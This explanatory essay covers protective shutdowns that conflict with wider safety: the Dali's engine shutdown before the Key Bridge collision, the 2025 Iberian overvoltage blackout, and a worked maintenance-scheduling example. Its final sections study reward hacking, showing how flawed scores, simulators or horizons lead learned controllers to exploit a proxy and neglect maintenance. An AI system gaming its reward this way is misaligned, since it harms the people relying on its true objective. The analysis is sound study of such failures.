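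The second blackout also took away the crew's best chance to restart the main engine. After the first blackout, the cooling pumps were due to restart at 1:43, only 21 seconds before the power failed again. They were next due at 3:21, 48 seconds before the ship hit the pier. The NTSB thinks the second blackout would probably not have happened if the crew had been using the regular fuel pumps. The crew would then have had nearly two and a half minutes with cooling available before the impact. It is uncertain whether they could have restarted the engine and turned a ship of that size in that time.

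### Who chose the setting

The shutdown for low cooling-water pressure existed because of a rule that no longer applied when the ship entered service. The ship's first owner had asked HHI to follow the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that required the shutdown. By delivery in 2015, the owner had switched to the American Bureau of Shipping, which did not require the shutdown but allowed it if the crew could override it. HHI therefore kept the shutdown and added the six-second option to cancel it.

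HHI said it had based the settings partly on recommendations from the engine's designer, now called Everllence. Everllence told investigators that it had not "specified or encouraged" a shutdown for low cooling-water pressure on this type of engine, and that only Germanischer Lloyd's rules had required it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both of them the rule played a part. Once the rule was gone, nobody seems to have asked whether the ship would be safer without the shutdown.

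The NTSB concluded that the setting met classification standards when the ship was built, but endangered the ship by making the main engine unavailable after the first blackout. It listed the setting as a safety concern that was "not causal to the initial underway blackout", which is correct because the engine stopped eight seconds after the power failed. But the blackout damaged the bridge only because the ship lost propulsion and steering, and the statement of probable cause includes that loss. By the test Leyman applied to Warsaw, whether a correction would have reduced the harm, the setting may well be a cause. This is uncertain because the investigators did not claim that a running engine would have saved the bridge. They also found that the bridge's owner had never assessed its vulnerability to a ship collision, although its risk of collapse was almost 30 times the accepted threshold.

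Several recommendations deal with the conflict directly:

- The ship's operator, Synergy, should find its other ships with the same engine model and make sure that low cooling-water pressure does not automatically stop them.
- HHI should identify the active ships it built with that engine and the Germanischer Lloyd setting, and warn their owners.
- The US Coast Guard should study ways to keep propulsion and steering working on large single-engine cargo ships in restricted waters.

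These recommendations are narrower than the problem. The first two cover a single engine model, but other engines whose cooling pumps depend on the same electrical supply could have the same conflict. The NTSB also asked ClassNK to share lessons from the accident with other classification societies, highlighting wire labels, thermal inspections and emergency generators. It did not ask any society to change its rules on main-engine shutdowns.

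### When damaging the engine is the better choice

A shutdown makes sense if the engine is worth more than whatever the ship might hit without it. Near a bridge, that is very unlikely. Suppose a new main engine costs $30 million and running without cooling water is certain to destroy the old one. Replacing the Key Bridge is estimated to cost at least $4.3 billion. On those figures, keeping the engine running is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of destroying the bridge by more than 0.7 percentage points, even without counting lives. In mid-ocean, shutting down can be the better choice, because a ship with nothing to hit may safely drift for an hour, while a ruined engine could leave it stranded for days.

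This comparison assumes that the engine can run long enough to be useful. The NTSB's analysis of the shutdown does not estimate how long the Dali's engine would have lasted without cooling water, but a rough calculation is possible. The power a propeller needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so at 40 per cent of maximum speed the engine would have been producing only about 6 per cent of its full power, or 2,700 kilowatts. Suppose that 500 kilowatts of heat passed into the cooling water, that the engine held two tonnes of it, and that the water could warm by 15 degrees before boiling. Then:

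- heat absorbed before boiling = 2,000 kg × 4.2 kJ/kg per degree × 15 degrees = 126,000 kJ
- time available = 126,000 kJ ÷ 500 kW = about 250 seconds

The heat, the water volume and the temperature margin are all guesses. Water next to the hottest metal would boil sooner, but the metal would also absorb some heat. An engine turning that slowly could plausibly have lasted until the cooling pumps restarted at 1:43, perhaps without serious damage.

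Fuel as well as cooling limited how long the main engine could run. Its fuel pumps had stopped, and the NTSB says that it would have kept turning only until it ran out of fuel or the second blackout occurred. Cancelling the shutdown would therefore have gained at most 1 minute 56 seconds of propulsion, just over a minute of it after the crew had regained the rudder. If the generators had been using their regular fuel pumps instead of the flushing pump, the main engine might have run until the ship reached the bridge.

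Viking Sky's engineers faced a different choice because their generators had lost oil, and a heavily loaded engine with no oil film may destroy its bearings before the crew can make use of the extra time. Ignoring the shutdown might have given the ship another minute or two of power, but it needed power for hours to get away from the shore. The crew later saved the ship with the same generators that had shut down at 13:58. If they had seized, adding oil would not have helped, and the fourth generator had no working turbocharger.

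There is still a case for treating the last running generator differently from the others, because stopping it leaves the ship with no propulsion rather than just less power. Since the oil was sloshing, a slightly longer delay before the final shutdown might have let the pump draw oil again on the next roll. But generator 2 ran for only about two minutes after its first restart, which suggests that the tanks held too little oil for a delay to help for long. A delay would also have risked damaging a machine that the crew needed for the recovery.

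The Dali already had a better response to a loss of cooling water than stopping the engine. Cancelling the shutdown would have slowed the engine to 40 per cent speed, which reduces heat while keeping some propulsion. This is the same sort of compromise as the drone flying a little slower and landing with a little less battery. But HHI had made the engine stop by default and slow down only if someone cancelled the shutdown. If the engine had slowed automatically and stopped only when a person ordered it, the ship would still have had propulsion after six seconds of confusion on the bridge.

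Under this arrangement, if cooling fails in mid-ocean and the crew respond slowly, they may lose an engine that an automatic shutdown would have saved. One solution is to let the captain block the shutdown before entering a harbour or narrow channel and restore it at sea, much as some other industries provide an emergency bypass for protective systems. The captain can take the ship's location into account, which the engine's safety system cannot, and can decide while there is still time to think. But a manual setting can be left in the wrong position, as the Dali's breakers were. The setting recommended to Synergy, which has no automatic shutdown for low cooling-water pressure, avoids that problem but somewhat increases the risk to the engine.

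On Viking Sky, the useful decisions had to be made well before the shutdown. The engineers could have added oil that morning, when the level alarms were sounding. Three years earlier, the management company could have told them how much oil to keep in the tanks.

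## The Iberian blackout of 2025: power plants that disconnected to protect themselves

On 28 April 2025, power plants across Spain disconnected from the grid to protect their equipment from high voltage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained. At 12:33 p.m., all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

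The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate it. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on the causes in March 2026. A committee set up by the Spanish government had already reported in June 2025.

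### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage pushes current through a wire, much as pressure pushes water through a pipe. Spain's main transmission network runs at a nominal 400 kilovolts (kV), and a second network runs at 220 kV. Excessive voltage can break through insulation and destroy electronics, so power plants have overvoltage protection. A relay measures the voltage and, if it exceeds a threshold, opens a circuit breaker immediately or after a short delay.

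Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), heats water and turns motors. Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of connected equipment, doing no net work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

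A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its electric field produces a fairly steady amount, while its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the current. A heavily loaded line therefore absorbs reactive power overall, but a lightly loaded one produces it and raises the voltage. Spain's lines were lightly loaded at midday on 28 April, when demand was 25,184 MW, a little over half the record. The US Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2025), adds that the 400 kV network carries little power when solar plants are near the places they supply.

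Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had two main ways to absorb the surplus reactive power. Its staff could manually switch in shunt reactors, which are large coils, or it could rely on conventional power stations, whose generators can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises. Eleven nuclear, coal and gas stations were running and were required to do this. In a separate analysis, EPRI found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest recorded in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

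### A fixed ratio of reactive to active power

Renewable sources supplied 82 per cent of Spain's electricity at 12:30. Most Spanish renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, which keeps their reactive power in a constant ratio to their active power. For example, a plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar will absorb only 10 Mvar when its output falls to 50 MW, whatever the voltage.

Such a plant helps hold the voltage down while its output is steady. When its output falls, it absorbs less reactive power, and the lines that carried its output, now less loaded, produce more of it. Both effects raise the voltage. A plant in voltage-control mode would instead absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose, within the limits of its equipment.

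From about 10:30, two hours before the blackout, solar output dropped suddenly when it should still have been climbing, and the weather did not explain the drop. The government's committee thinks the most plausible reason is that prices in the short-term electricity market had just turned negative, to around −€10 per megawatt-hour, so producers could make money by generating less. The voltage rose as solar output fell. The plants were meeting a commercial objective, but their control mode meant that each change in output disturbed the voltage. The panel found that some plants changed their output so fast that the effect was comparable to switching equipment on or off.

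### The half-hour before the collapse

Two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between generators in different parts of the grid, preceded the blackout. If the swings grow, they can split the grid or bring it down. The panel traced the first episode, which began at 12:03, to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. The government's committee identified one solar plant in Badajoz whose output swung by about 70 per cent of its previous level. The second episode, at 12:19, was a slower and more familiar swing of the whole Iberian Peninsula against central Europe.

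Red Eléctrica responded to the oscillations with measures it had agreed in advance with the French operator. It reduced exports and connected extra transmission lines, which ties the grid together more firmly. Operators had left those lines disconnected because demand was low and connecting them would raise the voltage. Reducing exports also raised the voltage, because it left the lines more lightly loaded. The measures damped the oscillations but made the voltage harder to control. Putting the oscillations first was reasonable, since they were the more immediate danger and the voltage was still within its limits.

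The oscillations also interfered with the use of the reactors. Voltage dipped during the swings, briefly to below 375 kV at one substation, so Red Eléctrica disconnected eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. Red Eléctrica connected five between 12:26 and 12:28, when the voltage rose again. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Red Eléctrica had also asked for another thermal power station in the south to start up, but the quickest needed an hour and a half.

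### Ninety seconds

From 12:32:00, the voltage rose across the whole transmission network. At the Olmedilla substation, it went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Large renewable plants were reducing their output and, because they ran at a fixed power factor, also absorbing less reactive power.

At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada. Through it, a group of wind and solar plants had been delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar. From then on, the same sequence repeated itself:

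1. The voltage at a plant rises above the threshold of its relay.
2. The relay disconnects the plant to protect the equipment.
3. The grid loses the reactive power that the plant was absorbing, and nearby lines carry less current and produce more reactive power.
4. The voltage rises further at other plants.
5. Another relay reaches its threshold.

The times and quantities below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine.

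| Time | Event | Change (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
| From 12:32:00 | Local networks draw more from the main grid, partly because rooftop panels disconnect | 317 |
| 12:32:57 | Transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
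| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | Last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | Direct-current link to France disconnects | – |

The Granada disconnection had little effect on the supply of active power. The grid's frequency, which falls when generation is below demand, recovered after about three seconds, and Spain's exports to France dropped by about 450 MW. But the disconnection also reduced the absorption of reactive power, and nothing replaced it quickly enough. By 12:33:00 the voltage was above 430 kV at several points, and 16 seconds later the Badajoz plants began to disconnect.

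Spain and Portugal had automatic defence plans, which disconnect customers when the frequency falls. The plans worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers unloads the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so it can raise the voltage further. This conflict between restoring frequency and limiting voltage probably made little difference in the blackout, because Iberia had already lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid when the first automatic disconnections, of pumps at hydroelectric plants, came at 12:33:20.

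To damp the oscillations, the operators had set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 MW, and it kept exporting while Spain was losing generation. Simulations in Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema* suggest that the connection to France would also have failed with the link in its normal mode. That seems plausible, because changing the active power the link carried could not have replaced the reactive absorption lost across southern Spain.

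The voltage rise was also too brief to count as a voltage violation under Europe's system for classifying grid incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a passage of the final report stating that the voltage in Spain exceeded 110 per cent of nominal for 16 seconds.

### Settings that broke the rules

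Spanish rules required generators on the 400 kV network to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that did not match the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some had thresholds below the required limit, and others disconnected without the delay that would have let a short voltage spike pass.

Whether a plant disconnected also depended on where its relay measured the voltage. Enlit World reports that some thresholds applied to voltages measured somewhere other than the point where the plant joined the grid. The government's committee concluded that the relay at Granada acted on high voltage at the 220 kV side of the transformer, on equipment that the generators owned jointly. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage on the 400 kV side was still below 435 kV.

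Suppose a hypothetical plant's transformer is set to give 231 kV on the plant's side when the grid is at 400 kV, and a relay on that side trips at 242 kV, 10 per cent above the nominal 220 kV. The relay will disconnect the plant when the grid reaches 419 kV, although a 10 per cent margin on the grid side would allow 440 kV. An engineer who checked only that the relay was set 10 per cent above nominal would miss the problem.

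The Badajoz disconnections are harder to judge. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives a measured voltage of 435.4 kV on the 400 kV grid at the time of the first one. The panel warned that the loss of the plants might have affected that figure because of how the instruments calculate and time-stamp voltage. An error of half a kilovolt could therefore change the judgement of whether a plant with a 435 kV limit had complied. The factual report could not establish why these plants disconnected.

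Later disconnections are easier to justify. At 12:33:18.4, one plant disconnected when the voltage at its substation was 443.8 kV, higher than any rule required it to withstand. The committee considered further disconnections expected from that point on. Some plants had disconnected too early, which helped raise the voltage to levels that justified the later disconnections.

Correct settings alone seem a weak defence when people have to operate the reactors by hand, because they may leave little time to react. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage at Olmedilla was 428 kV and rising by about 0.26 kV a second. At that rate it would have reached 435 kV in 27 seconds and 440 kV in 46. Red Eléctrica had connected five reactors in about two minutes shortly before, so half a minute might have been enough to connect one or two more if staff had reacted immediately. The voltage might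 also have levelled off without the first disconnections.

### Rules that allowed the conflict

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Spain did not require any of its older plants to stay connected above 435 kV. These plants could therefore be permitted to disconnect while the grid was still at a permitted voltage. Newer plants had a margin of 5 kV, or just over 1 per cent. As with the Dali's restart times, an engineer could have found this conflict by comparing numbers in existing documents.

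Lowering the operating limit to 420 kV would not by itself have stopped the cascade, because the voltage was already below that level when it began to rise at 12:32. The lower limit would have helped indirectly, by giving operators a reason to schedule more voltage control beforehand and to treat 425 kV as an emergency.

Renewable plants also kept a fixed power factor because the rules required it. EPRI notes that Spain had for many years required these plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Red Eléctrica planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025. A fixed ratio is simple to specify and check, and it has little effect on voltage when renewable plants supply a small share of the electricity. By April 2025 they supplied most of it, so the fixed ratio had become a large source of instability.

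Conventional power stations had a stricter duty to match their reactive power to a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time. Several large generators fell short, though the panel allows that some may have had exemptions. Missing the target had no financial consequence. The rule also did not specify how quickly a generator must respond to a change in voltage, so a station could meet the target and still do little in the 90 seconds that mattered.

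Small rooftop systems had little obligation to stay connected during high voltage, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, which convert solar panels' direct current into alternating current, show that rooftop systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose. Thousands of household systems with similar settings can act like one large power station.

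There had been some warning, because overvoltage protection had disconnected power plants in earlier years. EPRI's slides include counts of these plants and cite a 2023 presentation by a Red Eléctrica engineer. If the counts came from that presentation, the operator knew well before the blackout that high voltage was making plants disconnect. Each disconnection would have been minor on a normal day. The panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, which would treat these small events as tests of the protection settings.

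### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that a series of circumstances had taken the grid far beyond the N-1 criterion. This usual standard of grid security requires the system to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line or a power station. It also called for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent further "incorrect" disconnections, and for a service in which all generation provides dynamic voltage control.

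The N-1 criterion is most useful when failures are independent. The grid lost far more than one element, but those losses were linked, because high voltage affected every plant in the area at once and each loss made the next more likely. It is therefore fair to ask why the system could not withstand the loss of a 355 MW group of plants, even if that group should have stayed connected.

The government's committee criticised both sides. Ordinary events such as changes in the market schedule caused large voltage swings that morning, which the committee took as evidence that the grid lacked enough dynamic voltage control. Enlit World summarises the committee's findings as a chain reaction of overvoltage disconnections together with miscalculations by Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

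The generators sponsored their own analysis through AELEC, an association of large electricity companies. INESC TEC, a research institute in Porto, worked on the study with a consultancy and contributed simulations (INESC TEC, 2025). The institute and the consultancy noted that the committee and Red Eléctrica saw the events differently, and that only Red Eléctrica held the information needed for a fuller analysis. They called their conclusions preliminary.

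The generators also withheld information. Gouverneur reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* that the European panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish generation and distribution companies. The government's committee asked 67 companies for permission to publish what they had supplied. One agreed, six refused, three wanted to approve the text first and 57 sent no explicit permission. The committee therefore left the names of most plants out of its published report. According to pv magazine, data gaps also kept the European panel from determining the cause of some disconnections. Outsiders cannot work out from these reports how many megawatts disconnected legally and how many disconnected in breach of the rules, and those figures would do the most to settle the argument.

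The final report does not assign liability. "There is no single cause," ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, told reporters, according to Euronews (2026). He is right, but some causes mattered more than others. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, whereas more inertia, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that renewable energy caused the blackout. The way Spain operated its renewable plants contributed, but those plants could have helped to control the voltage if the rules had required it.

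Since the day after the blackout, Red Eléctrica has run the grid in what it calls reinforced operation. EIC's *Informe final sobre l'apagada del 28 abril 2025 12.33 h* (2026), by Catalan industrial engineers, treats this change as a clue to what went wrong. The change suggests that the operator had safer options, but it does not show that a reasonable operator would have chosen them beforehand, at higher cost, to guard against a type of blackout that Europe had never had.

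### Changing the priority between plant and grid

Solar plants in California had also disconnected together, on a smaller scale, on 16 August 2016. Smoke from the Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on transmission lines, and the grid lost nearly 1,200 MW of solar power after one of them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that many inverters had misread the brief distortion of the voltage as a dangerously low frequency and disconnected at once. Others had paused because the voltage was low. The grid survived, but NERC asked owners to add a delay before inverters respond to such a frequency reading and to avoid pausing where possible. It later revised its standard on protection settings to cover these pauses, and in 2025 US regulators approved a further standard requiring inverter-based plants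 to keep operating through specified disturbances.

ENTSO-E's panel made similar recommendations for Europe. Small solar systems should be able to stay connected through periods of high voltage, and grid operators should check that protection settings match the needs of the grid. These measures give the grid priority for a limited time but still let a plant disconnect before its equipment is seriously damaged. A short delay often does little harm, because equipment can usually tolerate a brief overvoltage better than a long one. A common rule is necessary because one plant that stays connected cannot save the grid, so an owner has little reason to accept even that small risk voluntarily.

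The panel also wants to make disconnections less likely in the first place. It recommends that:

- generators use voltage control instead of a fixed power factor wherever possible
- grid operators automate their shunt reactors
- Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, like the rest of Europe
- plants change their output more gradually

The technology for all this already exists, but the recommendations are voluntary. The Spanish energy regulator, CNMC (2026), has proposed its own changes to the technical, operating and legal rules.

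Voltage control needs careful tuning, because thousands of fast controllers acting on the same voltage can interact. One company told the government's committee that the oscillation at 12:03 might have come from voltage controls. If so, badly tuned controllers could cause the kind of oscillations that led Red Eléctrica to connect more lines and cut exports, which raised the voltage. The panel's call for better models and monitoring of oscillations is therefore important to its plan for controlling voltage.

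## When should a machine stop for maintenance? A worked example

The protective shutdowns on ships and in power plants acted when damage was already close, but a factory usually has longer to decide when to stop a machine. Preventive maintenance, planned work on a machine that has not yet failed, reduces output now but makes a later failure less likely. Production and avoiding failure therefore conflict whenever a controller chooses between running the machine and stopping it. The example below uses an invented machine, simple enough to work out by hand, to show how a controller comes to do too little maintenance or too much.

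### The best schedule

The machine makes 10 units a shift. Its chance of failing is zero in the first shift after maintenance, 5 per cent in the second, 15 per cent in the third and 30 per cent in the fourth. If it fails during a shift, it produces nothing in that shift. Maintenance takes one shift and repair takes four, and either makes the machine as good as new. N is the number of shifts the machine runs before planned maintenance.

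Every return to new condition starts another cycle, so the long-run output per shift is the expected output of a cycle divided by its expected length. For N = 2:

- output = 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5 units
- length = 2 shifts of running + 0.95 × 1 of maintenance + 0.05 × 4 of repair = 3.15 shifts
- output per shift = 19.5 ÷ 3.15 = 6.19 units

For N = 3, the chance that the machine completes its third shift is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81 per cent. The rest of the calculation follows the same pattern.

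| N | Cycles that end in failure | Output per cycle | Shifts per cycle | Output per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10.0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 19.5 | 3.15 | 6.19 |
| 3 | 19% | 27.6 | 4.53 | 6.09 |
| 4 | 43% | 33.2 | 6.06 | 5.48 |

The best choice is N = 2. With N = 1 the machine spends half its time in maintenance, and with N = 4 it spends too much time in repair. The difference between N = 2 and N = 3 is less than 2 per cent, so a small error in the failure chances would matter little.

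More realistic models also have a best maintenance interval, neither too short nor too long. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) calculates the long-run cost of replacing a coating at different intervals. Replacing it about every 49.6 days costs the least, 65.7 per cent less than waiting for it to fail.

The best interval can also depend on conditions outside the machine. In *Total productive maintenance of make-to-stock production-inventory systems via artificial-intelligence-based iSMART*, Encapera, Gosavi and Murray trained a controller that chooses after each production cycle whether to produce or maintain. They score it by net revenue per unit of time, the same kind of ratio as in the table. In one of their examples, the best policy is to maintain after eight cycles if one finished unit is in stock, but after four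 if there are three, because stopping with little stock risks losing sales.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose the designer's score leaves out repair time, perhaps because another department keeps the repair records. The scores for N = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then 5.00, 6.61, 7.34 and 7.69. A controller that maximises the score will choose N = 4, which yields 5.48 units a shift once repair time is counted, 11 per cent less than N = 2.

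The designer could correct this by charging for each failure. A repair takes four shifts, each worth 6.19 units, so the right charge is about 25 units. Any charge between about 21 and 95 would make N = 2 the best choice, so a rough estimate is enough.

Counting a loss twice can have the same effect as leaving one out. Suppose the score includes all the time but also subtracts 10 units of lost production for each maintenance shift and nothing for repairs. The scores become 0, 3.17, 4.31 and 4.55, and N = 4 again scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems* (2021) describes a similar risk. Its simulation incurred downtime costs at every step, which would have penalised maintenance disproportionately. The designers scaled the reward because a learned controller might otherwise wait to avoid the penalty.

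Published benchmarks can have gaps of this kind too. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compares a planning program with learned controllers at scheduling maintenance for six bearings, using recorded wear data. Each working bearing costs 1 per time step, each maintenance action costs 25, and each failure incurs a one-time penalty, which the paper varies from 100 to 10,000. The cost formula includes no reward for what the bearings help produce, and a failed bearing adds no further cost.

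Over the 8,000 steps of a trial, keeping the longest-lived bearing running has a total cost of about 8,050. Letting it fail at the end of its 2,803-step life has a cost of 2,803 plus the penalty for failure, which is lower unless the penalty exceeds about 5,200. For the shortest-lived bearing, the break-even penalty is about 7,800. So at four of the five penalties tested, letting every bearing fail gives the lowest total cost. The learned controllers had lower costs than the planner when penalties were low, but part of that advantage may arise because the score adds no further cost after a machine fails.

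### Hackable scores

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise test for whether a score can mislead a controller in this way. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, such as "maintain after two shifts". Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its value under the proxy, the score that the designer actually uses. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ for which

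J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The score without repair time fails this test. Take N = 4 as π and N = 2 as π′. The true output is 5.48 against 6.19, but the proxy gives 7.69 against 6.61. (The formal definition uses a total over time instead of an average per shift, but the comparison works the same way.)

The result depends on which policies the controller may choose. If N = 1 and N = 2 are the only options, the faulty score ranks them correctly and is harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite list of policies, there is always a non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, subject to a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*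 (2026) adds.

An example of a robot that cleans three equally important rooms suggests what a designer can safely leave out of a reward. Rewarding the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a worse result never scores higher than a better one. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single item that remains. Leaving out repair time fails this test, because one repair loses about 25 units and an extra shift of running gains at most 10.

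The same mistake can be in the simulator instead of the score. Suppose the score correctly counts all time, but the simulated machine returns to new condition immediately after a failure. The controller receives the same four numbers and chooses N = 4. An engineer who checks only the reward formula would miss this error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it reverses the true order of two policies. It proves that every such case can be restated as a hackable reward, but not the other way round. It also shows that the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy for a finite list of policies do not guarantee a safe simulator.

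*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a score is hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy is good or bad. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition that addresses this, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if optimising it gives a lower true reward than that reference policy does.

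By that standard, whether the new controller improves the invented machine depends on the factory's old schedule. If that schedule was N = 1, a controller using the faulty score raises output from 5.00 to 5.48, and the managers may be pleased with it. If it was N = 2, output falls. Comparison with a poor old schedule can therefore hide an error in the score.

### How far ahead the controller looks

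A controller's horizon is how far ahead it counts gains and losses. Suppose the machine is new and the controller counts only the next three shifts. Running throughout gives 10 + 9.5 + 8.1 = 27.6 expected units. The best plan that includes maintenance is to run for one shift, maintain the machine in the next and run again in the third, which gives 20. The controller will not stop for maintenance, because the benefit would come after those three shifts.

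Counting output over a longer period changes the choice. Over five shifts, running the machine for two, maintaining it for one and running it for two more gives 38.0 units. Never maintaining it gives at most 37.2 units, if the fifth shift is at least as risky as the fourth.

Many controllers avoid a fixed end by planning again at every step, always looking the same distance ahead. With this method, a three-shift horizon is long enough for this machine. After two shifts of running, maintaining and then running twice would produce 19.5 units, while running three more times would produce at most 18.6, so the controller maintains, which is the best schedule. With a two-shift horizon it would keep running at that point, because 14.5 units beats 10. With a one-shift horizon it would never maintain. The horizon has to be long enough to include the output that maintenance makes possible.

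Learned controllers often have a gradual horizon instead of a sharp one. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count. A penalty of 1,000 for a failure 500 steps away counts as only 6.6 now, less than the 25 that maintenance costs in the bearing benchmark.

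Lee and colleagues report that their learned controllers tended towards no maintenance when the bearings' lives were longer than this effective horizon. The lives ranged from 515 to 2,803 steps. Discounting probably explains only part of this, because a controller that knows how much life remains can wait until a failure is close, when the penalty is barely discounted. Their planner looked only 20 steps ahead, replanned at every step and still produced schedules without failures. The delay may be a bigger problem during training, when the controller has to learn that a failure resulted from neglect hundreds of steps earlier.

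A designer can instead remove the discount by training on the long-run average, as Encapera and colleagues do. But looking further ahead makes a controller more dependent on an accurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a limit on the horizon within which a controller is safe from a relaxed form of exploitation. Slow wear calls for a long horizon, so a designer with a poor simulator may have to improve it before extending the horizon.

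### Penalties and limits

Designers who worry about failures may subtract a penalty *P* from the score for each one. If the score for the invented machine also counts all repair time, the score for N = 2 is (19.5 − 0.05*P*) ÷ 3.15, which falls below the 5.00 of N = 1 when *P* exceeds 75. The controller then maintains the machine after every shift, and the machine produces 19 per cent less than it could.

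Whether this is too much maintenance depends on what harm a failure causes besides lost time. If a failure could injure someone, 75 units may be far too low. If the designer chose a large number only as a precaution, the factory loses output for no benefit.

With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose a price. If at most 5 per cent of cycles may end in failure, only N = 1 and N = 2 are allowed, and the controller chooses N = 2. The limit also protects against the faulty score, which leaves out repair time, because these are the two schedules that score ranks correctly.

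The choice of N depends on the exact wording of the limit. N = 2 only just meets it, so a limit of 4 per cent would force N = 1. A limit of five failures per 100 shifts sounds similar but would allow N = 3, because the cycles are longer and the machine would fail about 4.3 times per 100 shifts. Optimising the faulty score would then give N = 3.

The planner in the bearing benchmark had the strictest possible limit on failures. Lee and colleagues made it treat any failure as infinitely bad, so raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 did not change its choices. The learned controllers, which were given a finite penalty, still allowed some failures when that penalty was high. For the invented machine, a ban on failures would mean N = 1. If even the first shift carried a small risk, the only way to satisfy the ban would be to produce nothing.

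Lee and colleagues also tried two simple ways of making the learned controllers more reliable. Multiplying the failure penalty during training had a negligible effect. They also tried an interlock that prevented the controller from doing nothing while any working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. This reduced failures more, but at a considerable cost, and did not match the planner. The controller could have satisfied the interlock by servicing any bearing, even a healthy one.

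### Measuring wear instead of counting shifts

The invented machine's controller knows only how many shifts have passed since maintenance. A controller that tracks degradation, the wear that lowers a machine's performance or raises its chance of failing, can respond to how hard the machine has worked. Li, Pangborn and Kovalenko (2026), in *Energy-Aware Integrated Proactive Maintenance Planning and Production Scheduling*, use a simple equation for this. For one machine, it is

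h(k+1) = h(k) − b·u(k) + w·m(k)

where:

- h(k) is the machine's health in hour k, from 1 (as new) to 0 (failed)
- u(k) is the number of units it processes in that hour
- b is the health it loses per unit
- m(k) is 1 if the machine is in maintenance during that hour and 0 if not
- w is the health that an hour of maintenance restores

In the simulated battery-pack factory, b is 0.0005, so a machine that processes 20 units an hour loses 1 percentage point of health an hour. For the slowest machines, an hour of maintenance restores 20 points. Even before it fails, a worn machine is slower and uses more electricity. At 60 per cent health, a machine has 60 per cent of its original capacity. The controller must keep every machine at or above that level at the end of each day, a constraint of the same kind as the 5 per cent limit.

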